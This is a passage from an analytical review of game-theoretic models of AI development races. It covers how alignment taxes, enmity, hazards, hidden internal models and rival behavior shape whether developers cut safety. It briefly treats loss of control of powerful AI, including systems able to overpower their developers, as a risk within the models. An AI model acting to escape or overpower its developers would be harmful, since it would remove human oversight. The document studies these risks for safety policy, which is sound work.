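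Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With μ at 2 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 0% to 60% if no team knows any capability, and from 42% to 67% if every team knows all capabilities. The exception is when the tax is low and capabilities are private knowledge, because a larger field then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reports a similar result in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and disaster becomes more likely if artificial general intelligence arrives.

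The formula includes enmity and the number of teams as well as the tax, so halving the enmity would cancel a doubling of the tax. Bova and colleagues studied one way to reduce enmity, a Windfall Clause, under which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. If every developer pledges half its prize and considers the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.625. They found that developers gain most from joining when competition is most dangerous, and a high tax makes competition more dangerous in this model. A high tax would therefore give a developer more reason to sign a binding agreement, even though it also tempts the developer to cut corners when acting alone. But the result assumes that the clause takes effect only if everyone signs and that the winner keeps its promise. They acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough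 to obstruct the courts.

### When unsafe development spreads

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their best response to one another. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who earn more, to study which behavior will spread through a population of developers.

Two players race through a number of development rounds and choose SAFE or UNSAFE in each. A safe player pays a cost c and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1. In every round they divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first also wins a large prize, B. A player that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Leaving out the chance that someone catches the unsafe player,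 a player's payoff in one round is:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* later used these payoffs in an experiment with people, setting b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

The model has two alignment taxes, the cost c and the lost speed, and their importance depends on the length of the race. If a player can win in a few rounds, the final prize outweighs everything earned on the way, so b and c hardly matter. The average payoff per round over the whole race, measured in units of what each of two safe players gets, is then approximately:

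| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2s(1 − p) | s(1 − p) |

An unsafe player facing a safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half, gets it s times sooner, and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Two safe players each do better than two unsafe players if s(1 − p) < 1, that is, if p > 1 − 1/s. To find out which behavior spreads, Han and colleagues compared how each does against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals. Safety does better against this mixture if 3s(1 − p) < 1, that is, if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

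Between these two thresholds, unsafe play spreads even though all players would earn more if everyone were safe. At s = 1.5, this happens for any p between 0.33 and 0.78. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for most of that range. Above p = 0.67 it becomes a trust dilemma, but a player who is safe alone does so badly that unsafe play still spreads.

If p stays at 0.75 and a higher tax raises s, safety spreads as long as unsafe players are less than 4/3 times as fast as safe ones. Between 4/3 and 4 times as fast, unsafe play spreads and leaves both players worse off than if both had played safe. Beyond 4 times as fast, the game becomes Deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual unsafe play to mutual safety. So in this model, a rising tax first creates the coordination problem and eventually removes it.

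Han and colleagues call that last region the innovation zone and warn that regulating it would reduce welfare. But they measure welfare by the racers' average payoff. They found that the thresholds for a short race stay the same when a disaster also hits the safe rival, but they didn't count harm to anyone outside the race. If a disaster would harm millions of bystanders, their result does little to justify leaving developers alone in a race with a 75% chance of one.

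In a long race, the cost c matters more than speed. Some players start safe and then copy their rival's last move. If nobody catches unsafe players, these copying players hold their own against consistently unsafe ones when p exceeds c/b. With b = 4, that threshold is 0.25 when c is 1 and 0.5 when c is 2. So a higher safety cost again means the danger must be greater to keep developers safe, though repeated contact helps because an unsafe player's advantage lasts only until its rival responds.

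More competitors widen the range in which unsafe play spreads even though it leaves everyone worse off, because at least one team is more likely to play unsafe and win. With five teams in a short race and s = 1.5, the range runs from 0.33 to 0.94. Who competes with whom also matters. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) put the players on networks in which each competed only with its neighbors. A grid where everyone had the same number of neighbors changed little, but unsafe play became much rarer when a few players had far more connections than the rest. This is only modestly reassuring for frontier AI, where a handful of developers all compete with one another.

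The model has a more basic weakness as a test of the second step. In a short race, an unsafe player that is only 1% faster still beats a safe one every time and takes the entire prize. Most of the temptation therefore comes from having any speed advantage at all, and the size of the advantage matters much less. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all arms races, and points out that AI development does not have to work that way.

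### How much a month is worth

Research involves luck, so the faster team does not always win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the Armstrong model. In their version, a better score raises a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee a win. They call a race decisive if a small lead in score greatly improves the odds of winning. If decisiveness is unlimited and everyone's capability is public, their model gives the same results as the Armstrong model.

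In the earlier example, decisiveness is the factor of 1.16 by which each month of lead multiplies the odds of winning. If the factor were only 1.03, skipping the twelve-month measure would raise the developer's chance of winning from 50% to 59%. That gain of 9 is smaller than the expected loss of 10, so the developer would take the measure after all. A safety measure that takes many months therefore tempts developers to skip it only if a lead of that length has a good chance of deciding the race.

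Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous. Public knowledge of capabilities can reveal a close race, in which both sides cut safety, or a wide gap, in which they compete less. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when the race is highly decisive and the rivals are hostile, because the first effect outweighs the second. It is safer when luck matters more.

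The paper uses the first atomic bomb as an illustration. Physicists published openly about nuclear fission while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States and Britain became confident that a bomb was feasible, and the American program grew enormously and became less cautious. This fits the model, but the Second World War had begun in the meantime and would explain the hurry just as well.

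How much a company gains by releasing a month earlier depends on the advantage of being first to market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists several sources of this advantage: early users supply data that improve the product, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to leave an AI system that has learned their habits. In the paper's model, two firms can each release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. When the first-mover advantage is large enough, both may release untested products even though they would earn more in total by waiting. Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, which is the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma.

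Waiting can also have a benefit that the race models leave out. If one firm releases its product first, the other learns from the results whether a similar product is safe. Choi and colleagues found that this can make firms hold back too long, each hoping the other will release first. In such cases a careful firm loses less by waiting than the length of the delay suggests. The benefit depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe product after an accident, which the model assumes but which may not be possible with very powerful AI.

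### Unequal taxes

A developer's chance of winning depends on its performance relative to its rivals, so an alignment tax that reduces everyone's performance by the same proportion doesn't change it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) sets that chance equal to the developer's share of all competitors' total performance. A developer with a performance of 100 against a rival's 80 therefore has a 56% chance. If a safety measure cuts both by a fifth, to 80 and 64, the chance is still 56%. If only the first developer adopts the measure, both have a performance of 80 and its chance drops to 50%.

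The temptation to cut safety therefore depends on the difference between a developer's own tax and its rivals'. A measure that delays every developer by twelve months gives none of them an advantage, while a two-month measure that only one developer takes puts it two months behind. When the tax is equal, complying doesn't put a developer behind as long as the others comply too, but each could still get ahead by secretly skipping the measure. A mandate has to be enforced to keep the tax equal.

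It also matters whether safety measures add the same number of months, the same percentage of time, or the same dollar cost to each developer's project. If two projects would take 20 and 24 months, a five-month pause for both keeps the gap at four months, while a rule that lengthens both by 25% widens it to five. The same dollar cost would be a heavier burden for the developer with less money.

Developers may also need different amounts of time to reach the same level of safety. Suppose that A has better methods and needs three months, while B needs nine. They start level, with the prize, loss and odds from the first example. If both are careful, A ends up six months ahead. Skipping its three months would add only 8 points to A's chance of winning, less than the expected loss of 10, so A stays careful. Skipping its nine months would raise B's chance from 29% to 61%, so B skips them. A would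 now gain 11 points by skipping too, which is more than the expected loss, so A also skips. A high tax on one developer can therefore lead another to cut safety, even if the second developer's own tax is low.

### What a lead can pay for

Most races also have a leader. Suppose that A would finish in 24 months without safety work and B in 30, and that B takes no precautions. If safety work delays A by four months, A finishes in month 28 and still wins by two months. If it delays A by nine, A finishes in month 33, three months after B. A therefore stays ahead only if the delay is less than its six-month lead.

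Luck makes this boundary less sharp. If each month of lead multiplies A's odds of winning by 1.16, a six-month lead gives A a 71% chance of winning, and spending four months on safety reduces that to 57%. A would still be the favorite, but the 14-point drop is larger than the expected loss of 10 points in the first example, so A would skip the measure. With a 24-month lead, the same four months would lower A's chance by only about 2 points. When luck plays a large part in the race, a leader needs a lead considerably longer than the tax to take the safety measure without greatly reducing its chance of winning.

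*Racing to the Precipice* calculates how much time the leader will spend on safety in a race without luck in which both sides know the gap. Suppose full safety takes 12 months and the leader is three months ahead. If the leader spends x months on safety, the follower can overtake only by spending less than x − 3, which makes its own AI more likely to cause a disaster. With an enmity of 1, the follower will take that risk if the leader spends more than three months. The leader therefore spends three months, a quarter of what full safety requires, and the chance of disaster is 75%. With an enmity of ½, the follower minds losing less and keeps more of its own precautions, so the leader can spend six months, twice its lead. In general, the leader can spend its lead divided by the enmity. If full safety took 24 months, a leader three months ahead could still spend only three months on safety at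 an enmity of 1, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 88%.

A leader may also use its lead late in the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes an equilibrium in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up.

If having a lead lets a developer be safer, giving one developer an advantage might help. Jensen and colleagues tested this in a model by varying the price each developer pays for computing power. A large enough subsidy to one developer could make the risk of disaster arbitrarily low, because its rivals could no longer compete and it could win while staying safe. Small subsidies often raised the risk. When safety and performance conflicted strongly, helping the weaker developer catch up encouraged both to cut corners. These results come from solving the model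 numerically at many chosen settings, so they are not proofs. They also assume that developers care about winning and not about having advanced AI sooner. If speed were valuable in itself, even an unchallenged leader would have some reason to hurry.

The follower's behavior also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, the follower will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same three researchers had earlier found that a wider gap makes a race riskier when hostility is high and safer when it is low. A long lead is therefore less reassuring if the follower would accept almost any risk to avoid losing.

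Developers can act only on how far ahead or behind they think they are. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly expanded its own program, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as a race that secrecy made more dangerous. The case is more about how many missiles each side built than how carefully it built them, but AI developers could misjudge each other's progress in the same way.

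*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 338 people played the game from Han and colleagues' model in pairs, each running an imaginary company. Players chose the unsafe action more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. The researchers found these patterns after their planned comparisons had shown no significant effect, so the patterns need confirmation. The unsafe action was also 1.5 times as fast as the safe one for every player, so the experiment can't show whether a larger speed advantage would have led more people to cut safety.

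## How shared danger can make restraint each developer's best choice

The last section mostly treated the danger of skipping safety measures as fixed. If harder alignment raises that danger enough, the race becomes a trust dilemma, because a disaster would also destroy the winner's prize.

### When winning is not worth the danger

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reach this conclusion from premises held by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and derive three dangers. First, a rival that is losing the race has reason to attack or sabotage the leading project before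 it finishes. Second, a system that can defeat any army could destroy the state that built it if that state loses control, and the rapid progress needed for such an advantage leaves little time to work out how to control it. Third, even a controlled system would let the few people in charge of it overpower their own government.

Their table gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 11 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman support the lower number with arguments about danger, not with estimates.

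Of the three dangers, only loss of control clearly gets worse as alignment gets harder. The other two would exist even if alignment were easy, so a race between states could still be a trust dilemma. Whether a race between companies in the same country is a trust dilemma depends more on alignment difficulty, because neither company has to fear an air strike from the other.

A state may build superintelligence even if it fears losing control of it. In one of the paper's examples, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, so it builds. Holding back would become the better choice if an agreement with inspections cut the 20% to below 10%, or if alignment were so hard that the chance of losing control was 30%.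 Greater difficulty makes building worse but doesn't make holding back worse, because the United States already counts a Chinese system as the worst possible outcome, whether or not China controls it.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) builds a similar table in stages, which makes it easier to see the effect of each assumption. The numbers are one side's payoffs.

| Assumption added | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Result |
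|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Nothing to gain by racing against a side that holds back |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

In this table, the game becomes a trust dilemma only when danger is combined with a smaller prize and gains from cooperation, such as joint work on safety and a lower risk of war. The argument for a smaller prize is that rivals could steal the leading model, sabotage it or stay close behind.

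But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the danger only from the payoff for mutual racing, and a side that races alone is also in a hurry. They note that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability. If having less time lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to below 3, danger would produce a trust dilemma without the other assumptions. The reduction might be smaller, since a side with no close competitor has less reason to hurry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the numbers, and they take no position on whether a side should race if it is certain that its rival will.

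A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how much danger is enough. Let p be the probability that a side fails to align the superintelligence it builds, W the value of winning, and D the harm of a disaster, with zero standing for a world where nobody builds one. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD. It does better to hold back alongside its rival if that number is negative, which means

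p > W / (W + D)

The threshold is 50% if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The harm of losing to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect how much trust each side needs. One commenter objected that the value of winning could be enormous for leaders who expect superintelligence to save them from aging and death.

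This formula leaves out the alignment tax because it assumes that a side loses nothing by holding back. Suppose instead that each side loses K in a joint pause, through delayed products or cures, and avoids this loss by building. The threshold becomes (W + K) / (W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a loss of half the value of winning raises the threshold from 10% to 15%, and a loss of the full value raises it to 20%. Harder alignment raises both p and K, so it makes restraint easier to sustain only if p rises faster than the threshold.

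Roussel and colleagues' model of two states ties danger more closely to the speed lost to precautions. A racing state accepts a 15% risk of a catastrophic loss of control if it wins, and it gains a matching amount of speed by skipping precautions. Suppose that the states are evenly matched, that the loser gets nothing, and that luck plays a modest part (an uncertainty setting of 0.1 in the model). The payoffs then imply that a state will pause if its rival pauses, as long as losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad, a state will pause even if its rival races. Between those values, the states are in a trust dilemma.

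Roussel and colleagues keep the risk at 15%, but their formulas also show what happens if alignment gets harder. Doubling the risk to 30% doubles both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it. The 1.6 falls to 0.6, because extra speed adds less and less to a state's chance of winning while the danger keeps growing. The 8.9 rises to about 21, because a state that pauses alone now has almost no chance of beating its much faster rival. In this model, harder alignment therefore makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, but it also makes a race harder to leave once both states are in it.

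### When developers can see each other's progress

These games give each side a single choice, but real developers can change speed from month to month and respond to each other. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing at full speed), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

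There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, may grow as that firm gets further above the threshold.

Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate of α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. The firms value later profits less than earlier ones, at a discount rate r.

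Suppose the firms are tied exactly at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. They can race, or they can pace by advancing with the threshold at speed g. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, their profits grow at α − β but they face the hazard. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate, and both firms are better off pacing if the hazard is higher than that.

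Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. By slowing from 1 to g, the leader gives up (1 − g)α in its own profit growth. The β term drops out because the rival goes at the same speed either way. In return, the leader avoids the hazard until its rival catches up, since the danger depends only on the more capable firm. Slowing down is worthwhile if the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α.

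These two comparisons produce the paper's main theorem, which covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold.

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not mutual racing in all circumstances |

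If the hazard changes with distance from the threshold, the theorem uses an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

None of the three ranges is a prisoner's dilemma. The lowest is Deadlock, since both firms earn more if they both race than if they both pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α and both firms prefer permanent pacing to a permanent race, they can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. The threat works because each firm sees the other's progress immediately, so neither can build a lead before its rival responds.

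When the effective hazard is in the middle range, the firms face a trust dilemma. In an example from the paper, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, r is 3, and the effective hazard is 0.9, between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. One firm is at the threshold with a small lead over the other. If it races, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it slows down and the follower catches up, they are worth 0.340 if the follower keeps racing, or 0.370 by the paper's formula if both firms then pace. The leader therefore gains from giving up its lead only if the follower stops racing once they are level, and it has to trust the follower to do so.

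### How harder alignment changes the balance

Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety research and the hazard as separate quantities, not as one measure of alignment difficulty, so the following is an inference from their theorem. Harder alignment slows safety research, which lowers g and favors racing. It also makes systems above the threshold more dangerous, which raises the hazard and favors pacing.

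The amount 1 − g is the share of full speed that a firm gives up by pacing, so it serves as the alignment tax in this model. Both cutoffs are proportional to it. What the firms can sustain therefore depends on the ratio of the hazard to 1 − g, or of danger to tax. With a constant hazard, α at 2 and β at 1, the theorem gives:

| Speed of safety research (g) | Tax (1 − g) | Cutoffs | Result at a hazard of 0.15 | Hazard needed to match the ratio at g = 0.9 |
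|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.01 and 0.02 | Racing ruled out | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.1 and 0.2 | Either possible | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 and 1.0 | Only racing | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.9 and 1.8 | Only racing | 1.35 |

A hazard of 0.15 means about a 14% chance of disaster per unit of time. That is enough to let the firms pace when safety research moves at nine-tenths of full speed, but not in the harder world where it moves at half speed. To put the firms in the same position there, the hazard would have to rise fivefold, to 0.75, or about a 53% chance of disaster per unit of time. The four-step argument holds in this model as long as the hazard rises by less than that.

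The tax also has a ceiling, since a developer can't go slower than a complete stop, while the hazard can keep rising. Lowering g from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplies the tax by ten, but lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 less than doubles it. Restraint is therefore most vulnerable when alignment turns out to be moderately hard instead of easy. Once pacing requires a developer to nearly stop, further difficulty adds little to the tax, and any extra danger favors restraint.

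Slower safety research can also raise the hazard by itself. If the danger grows with distance above the threshold, racing firms get into serious danger sooner when the threshold moves slowly. In the paper's example, the effective hazard is 0.9 at a g of 0.5. If g were 0.9 and each distance were just as dangerous as before, the effective hazard would be only about 0.26. Slowing safety research from 0.9 to 0.5 makes racing about 3.5 times as hazardous, but firms give up five times as much by pacing, so mutual racing becomes an equilibrium.

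Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in their model, slower safety research never makes pacing easier to sustain if the danger at each distance above the threshold stays the same. Harder alignment can therefore help only by making systems at a given distance more dangerous. Their proof assumes that each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the step before, so it doesn't cover accelerating danger, which might arise if systems became able to overpower their developers at some point well beyond the threshold.

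Patience also matters if the hazard grows with distance, because the danger is greatest late in a race, and a patient firm gives that danger more weight. In the same example, reducing the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12. This is above the cutoff of 1.0, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company that needs revenue quickly to satisfy investors would be harder to restrain. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate r cancels out of both comparisons, so patience does not affect the cutoffs.

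Restraint can also come too late. In this model, the danger comes from systems that already exist, so a pause doesn't end it until safety research catches up. During the wait, the firms remain exposed to the danger and their profits stop growing. If safety is far enough behind, they prefer to keep racing, even though they would have been willing to pace development from the start.

The limit can be low. With g at 0.9, a constant hazard of 0.15 and a discount rate of 3, two tied firms will wait only if they are less than about 0.02 above the threshold. If the unit of time is a year, that is about a week of progress at full speed. A discount rate of 1.5 extends it to almost four weeks. Firms with these discount rates are extremely impatient (the model requires r to exceed α − β, which is 1 here), so the durations aren't predictions about real companies. But a slow threshold makes the wait longer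 for any given overshoot. A developer that discovers late that alignment is hard may be in a much worse position to stop than one that knew from the start.

### Hidden models

So far, the model has let each firm see the other's progress immediately. Real companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, before a new capability becomes visible to the rival and starts to generate profits and risk. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it won't catch up, so each firm is again tempted to race, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

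The delay matters only if the effective hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In that range, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. This result also assumes that the hazard doesn't rise above (1 − g)α at any distance. Pacing is impossible below the range, and the firms can always sustain it above the range.

For a given delay, the hidden lead is larger when alignment is harder. A delay of 0.25 lets a firm get 0.025 ahead if g is 0.9 and 0.125 ahead if g is 0.5. A proportional rise in danger also no longer fully offsets the higher tax. With a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 0.15, the firms can sustain pacing at a g of 0.9 if the delay is at most about 0.33. At a g of 0.5, the longest workable delay is about 0.27, even with the hazard raised fivefold to 0.75. Harder alignment therefore makes it more important for developers to see each other's internal progress.

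Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal that progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Their model may understate the case for this because it assumes that a hidden system can't cause a disaster before its release. That assumption is doubtful if the main worry is that a developer will lose control of a system it is using internally.

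Visibility also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's simpler model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which leaves out safety research. Only further development is dangerous, so stopping ends the danger at once, and stopping is permanent. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the percentage rate at which further development would raise its profits. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and, with no competitor still developing, will prefer to stop too. The greater the danger, the sooner that point comes. Because the model has no safety research to slow down, it isolates the way shared danger can encourage restraint.

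But if news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. These equilibria also exist if each firm has too little trust that the other is rational rather than the kind that will never stop. Faster detection usually helps, but it also means a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and detection has to become much faster to restore it.

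These models have two firms, but the stopping point in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for any number of firms that can observe each other perfectly. In other settings, more competitors can weaken restraint. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, if the industry's total hazard at a given level of research effort stays the same. Shared danger also doesn't guarantee restraint in every model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms in a large enough market race even when they expect success to leave them worse off.

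*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also takes the speed of safety research as given. Firms can slow down to match it, but they can't speed it up by hiring alignment researchers or sharing methods, so the model can't show whether a higher hazard would lead them to invest more in safety. Firms in the model can lose only their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

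Finally, both firms know exactly how dangerous it is to pass the threshold. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.9, a hazard of 0.15 is enough for them to sustain pacing. If they believed the hazard was half that, 0.075, it would be below the cutoff of 0.1 and they would both race.

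## Why greater danger can fail to slow a race

Danger gives a developer a reason to slow down only if slowing down makes the developer safer. In the models of the last section, slowing down usually did, because a rival could see it and do the same. But if a rival goes ahead regardless, or if safety research moves so slowly that a month of waiting achieves little, the danger can grow enormously without giving anyone a reason to slow down.

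### When the rival will deploy anyway

A company that could build a factory now or next year has a real option, which is the right to make an irreversible investment later. This option is worth more when the investment could go badly wrong, which gives the company a reason to wait. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan applies this theory to two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. He argues that waiting loses its value when a disaster would hit both states and the winner takes everything.

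The value of the technology, V, moves at random as research proceeds. The first state to deploy is the leader, which pays a cost I and ends the game. With probability s, which rises with the time spent on safety research, the leader's system is aligned and the leader receives V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. The follower could in principle get a share of V, but Tan sets it close to zero, on the view that the leader's system would dominate the follower economically and militarily. With no share at all, the payoffs are:

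leader: sV − (1 − s)D − I

follower: −(1 − s)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it drops out when the state compares the two. Leading is better than following whenever V is greater than I/s, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Compared with a world where nobody deploys, though, the leader gains only if its payoff is above zero, which requires V to be greater than (I + (1 − s)D)/s. Between these two thresholds is what Tan calls the suicide region. Each state would rather deploy than let the other do it, although both expect to end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose that V is 100, I is 10 and s is 80%:

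| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from leading | Values of V in the suicide region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 70 | 12.5 to 37.5 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 | 12.5 to 262.5 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 | 12.5 to 2,512.5 |

A worse catastrophe raises the upper threshold and leaves the lower one unchanged, so the region between them widens. Although the model has a real-options setting, neither threshold depends on how V moves over time, because Tan derives both by comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment.

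Tan varies the size of the catastrophe, but harder alignment would mostly lower s, the chance of success after a given amount of safety research. If s falls from 80% to 40% while D stays at 100, the leader's payoff drops from 50 to −30 and the follower's from −20 to −60. Deployment becomes a bad bet even for the leader, but both states still prefer to lead. Restraint increases slightly because the lower threshold rises from 12.5 to 25 as the prize becomes less likely, but the upper threshold rises from 37.5 to 175.

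Greater danger can even speed up this race if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose each believes its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 70% chance. Leading is then worth 80 more than following if D is 100, and 170 more if D is 1,000. Tan calls the extra amount the saviour premium and finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. Tan therefore also doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race. It would convince states that D is large, but that would change nothing if they consider themselves equally careful, and would make them hurry if each thinks it is more careful than its rival.

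All of these results depend on the follower's payoff. The follower faces the same danger as the leader because Tan assumes that if one state doesn't deploy, its rival will deploy a system at least as dangerous. Tan drops this assumption in a comparison with nuclear deterrence. In that case, a state that decides against a first strike survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero, and the prize needed to justify a strike rises with D.

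Most real decisions fall between the two cases. Let q be the probability that the rival deploys an equally dangerous system if the first state waits, and let a world where neither deploys count as zero. Waiting then has an expected cost of q(1 − s)D, and deploying is better only if

V > (I + (1 − q)(1 − s)D) / s

The danger cancels out completely only when q is 1. In the example with V at 100 and s at 80%, a state waits if q is below 65% when D is 1,000, and if q is below 96.5% when D is 10,000. If the catastrophe is bad enough, a state therefore waits unless it is almost certain its rival will go ahead.

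Danger can still discourage racing even when somebody is sure to build the technology. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that exactly one of two countries will develop it, and that it will be riskier if that country accelerated by neglecting precautions. The paper finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides exceed the advantage of being first, though the countries may still accelerate. If both countries hold back, the system is safer, whereas in Tan's model holding back leaves the danger the same or makes it worse.

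Tan answers that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while the cancellation effect applies once the race is under way. That fairly describes the final days before deployment, but a race that lasts several years contains many earlier decisions about speed, and the rival's behavior is still undecided when most of them are made. Tan accepts something close to this when discussing monitoring. If inspections show that the rival cannot deploy for a long time, the leader can safely go back to weighing the danger. Near the end, a state might learn from the same inspections that it is about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system first.

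Tan's first remedy is a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys, so it does not cancel out. The penalty would have to be twice D to make the leader as cautious as a planner who counts both states' losses, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral against a global catastrophe. The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received half of V, neither state would gain by leading. In the example, giving the follower 40% produces the planner's level of caution when D is 100, but about 49% is needed when D is 1,000.

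### More rivals

A developer with more rivals has more reason to expect at least one of them to deploy. If each rival independently has a 50% chance of deploying, q is 50% with one rival, 75% with two and 94% with four. With D at 1,000, the developer in the example would wait with one rival but deploy with two.

Similar reasoning explains why firms in a large enough market race at an expected loss in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three researchers, explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

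The number of firms at which this begins also determines how giving every firm more resources affects risk. The technology always arrives sooner. With few firms, the extra resources can also make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Past that number, they increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore raise risk in an industry with few firms and lower it in one with many.

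### A lab's share of the danger

A developer can give danger too little weight even if its rivals' plans are uncertain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models labs that each bear only part of the danger their speed creates.

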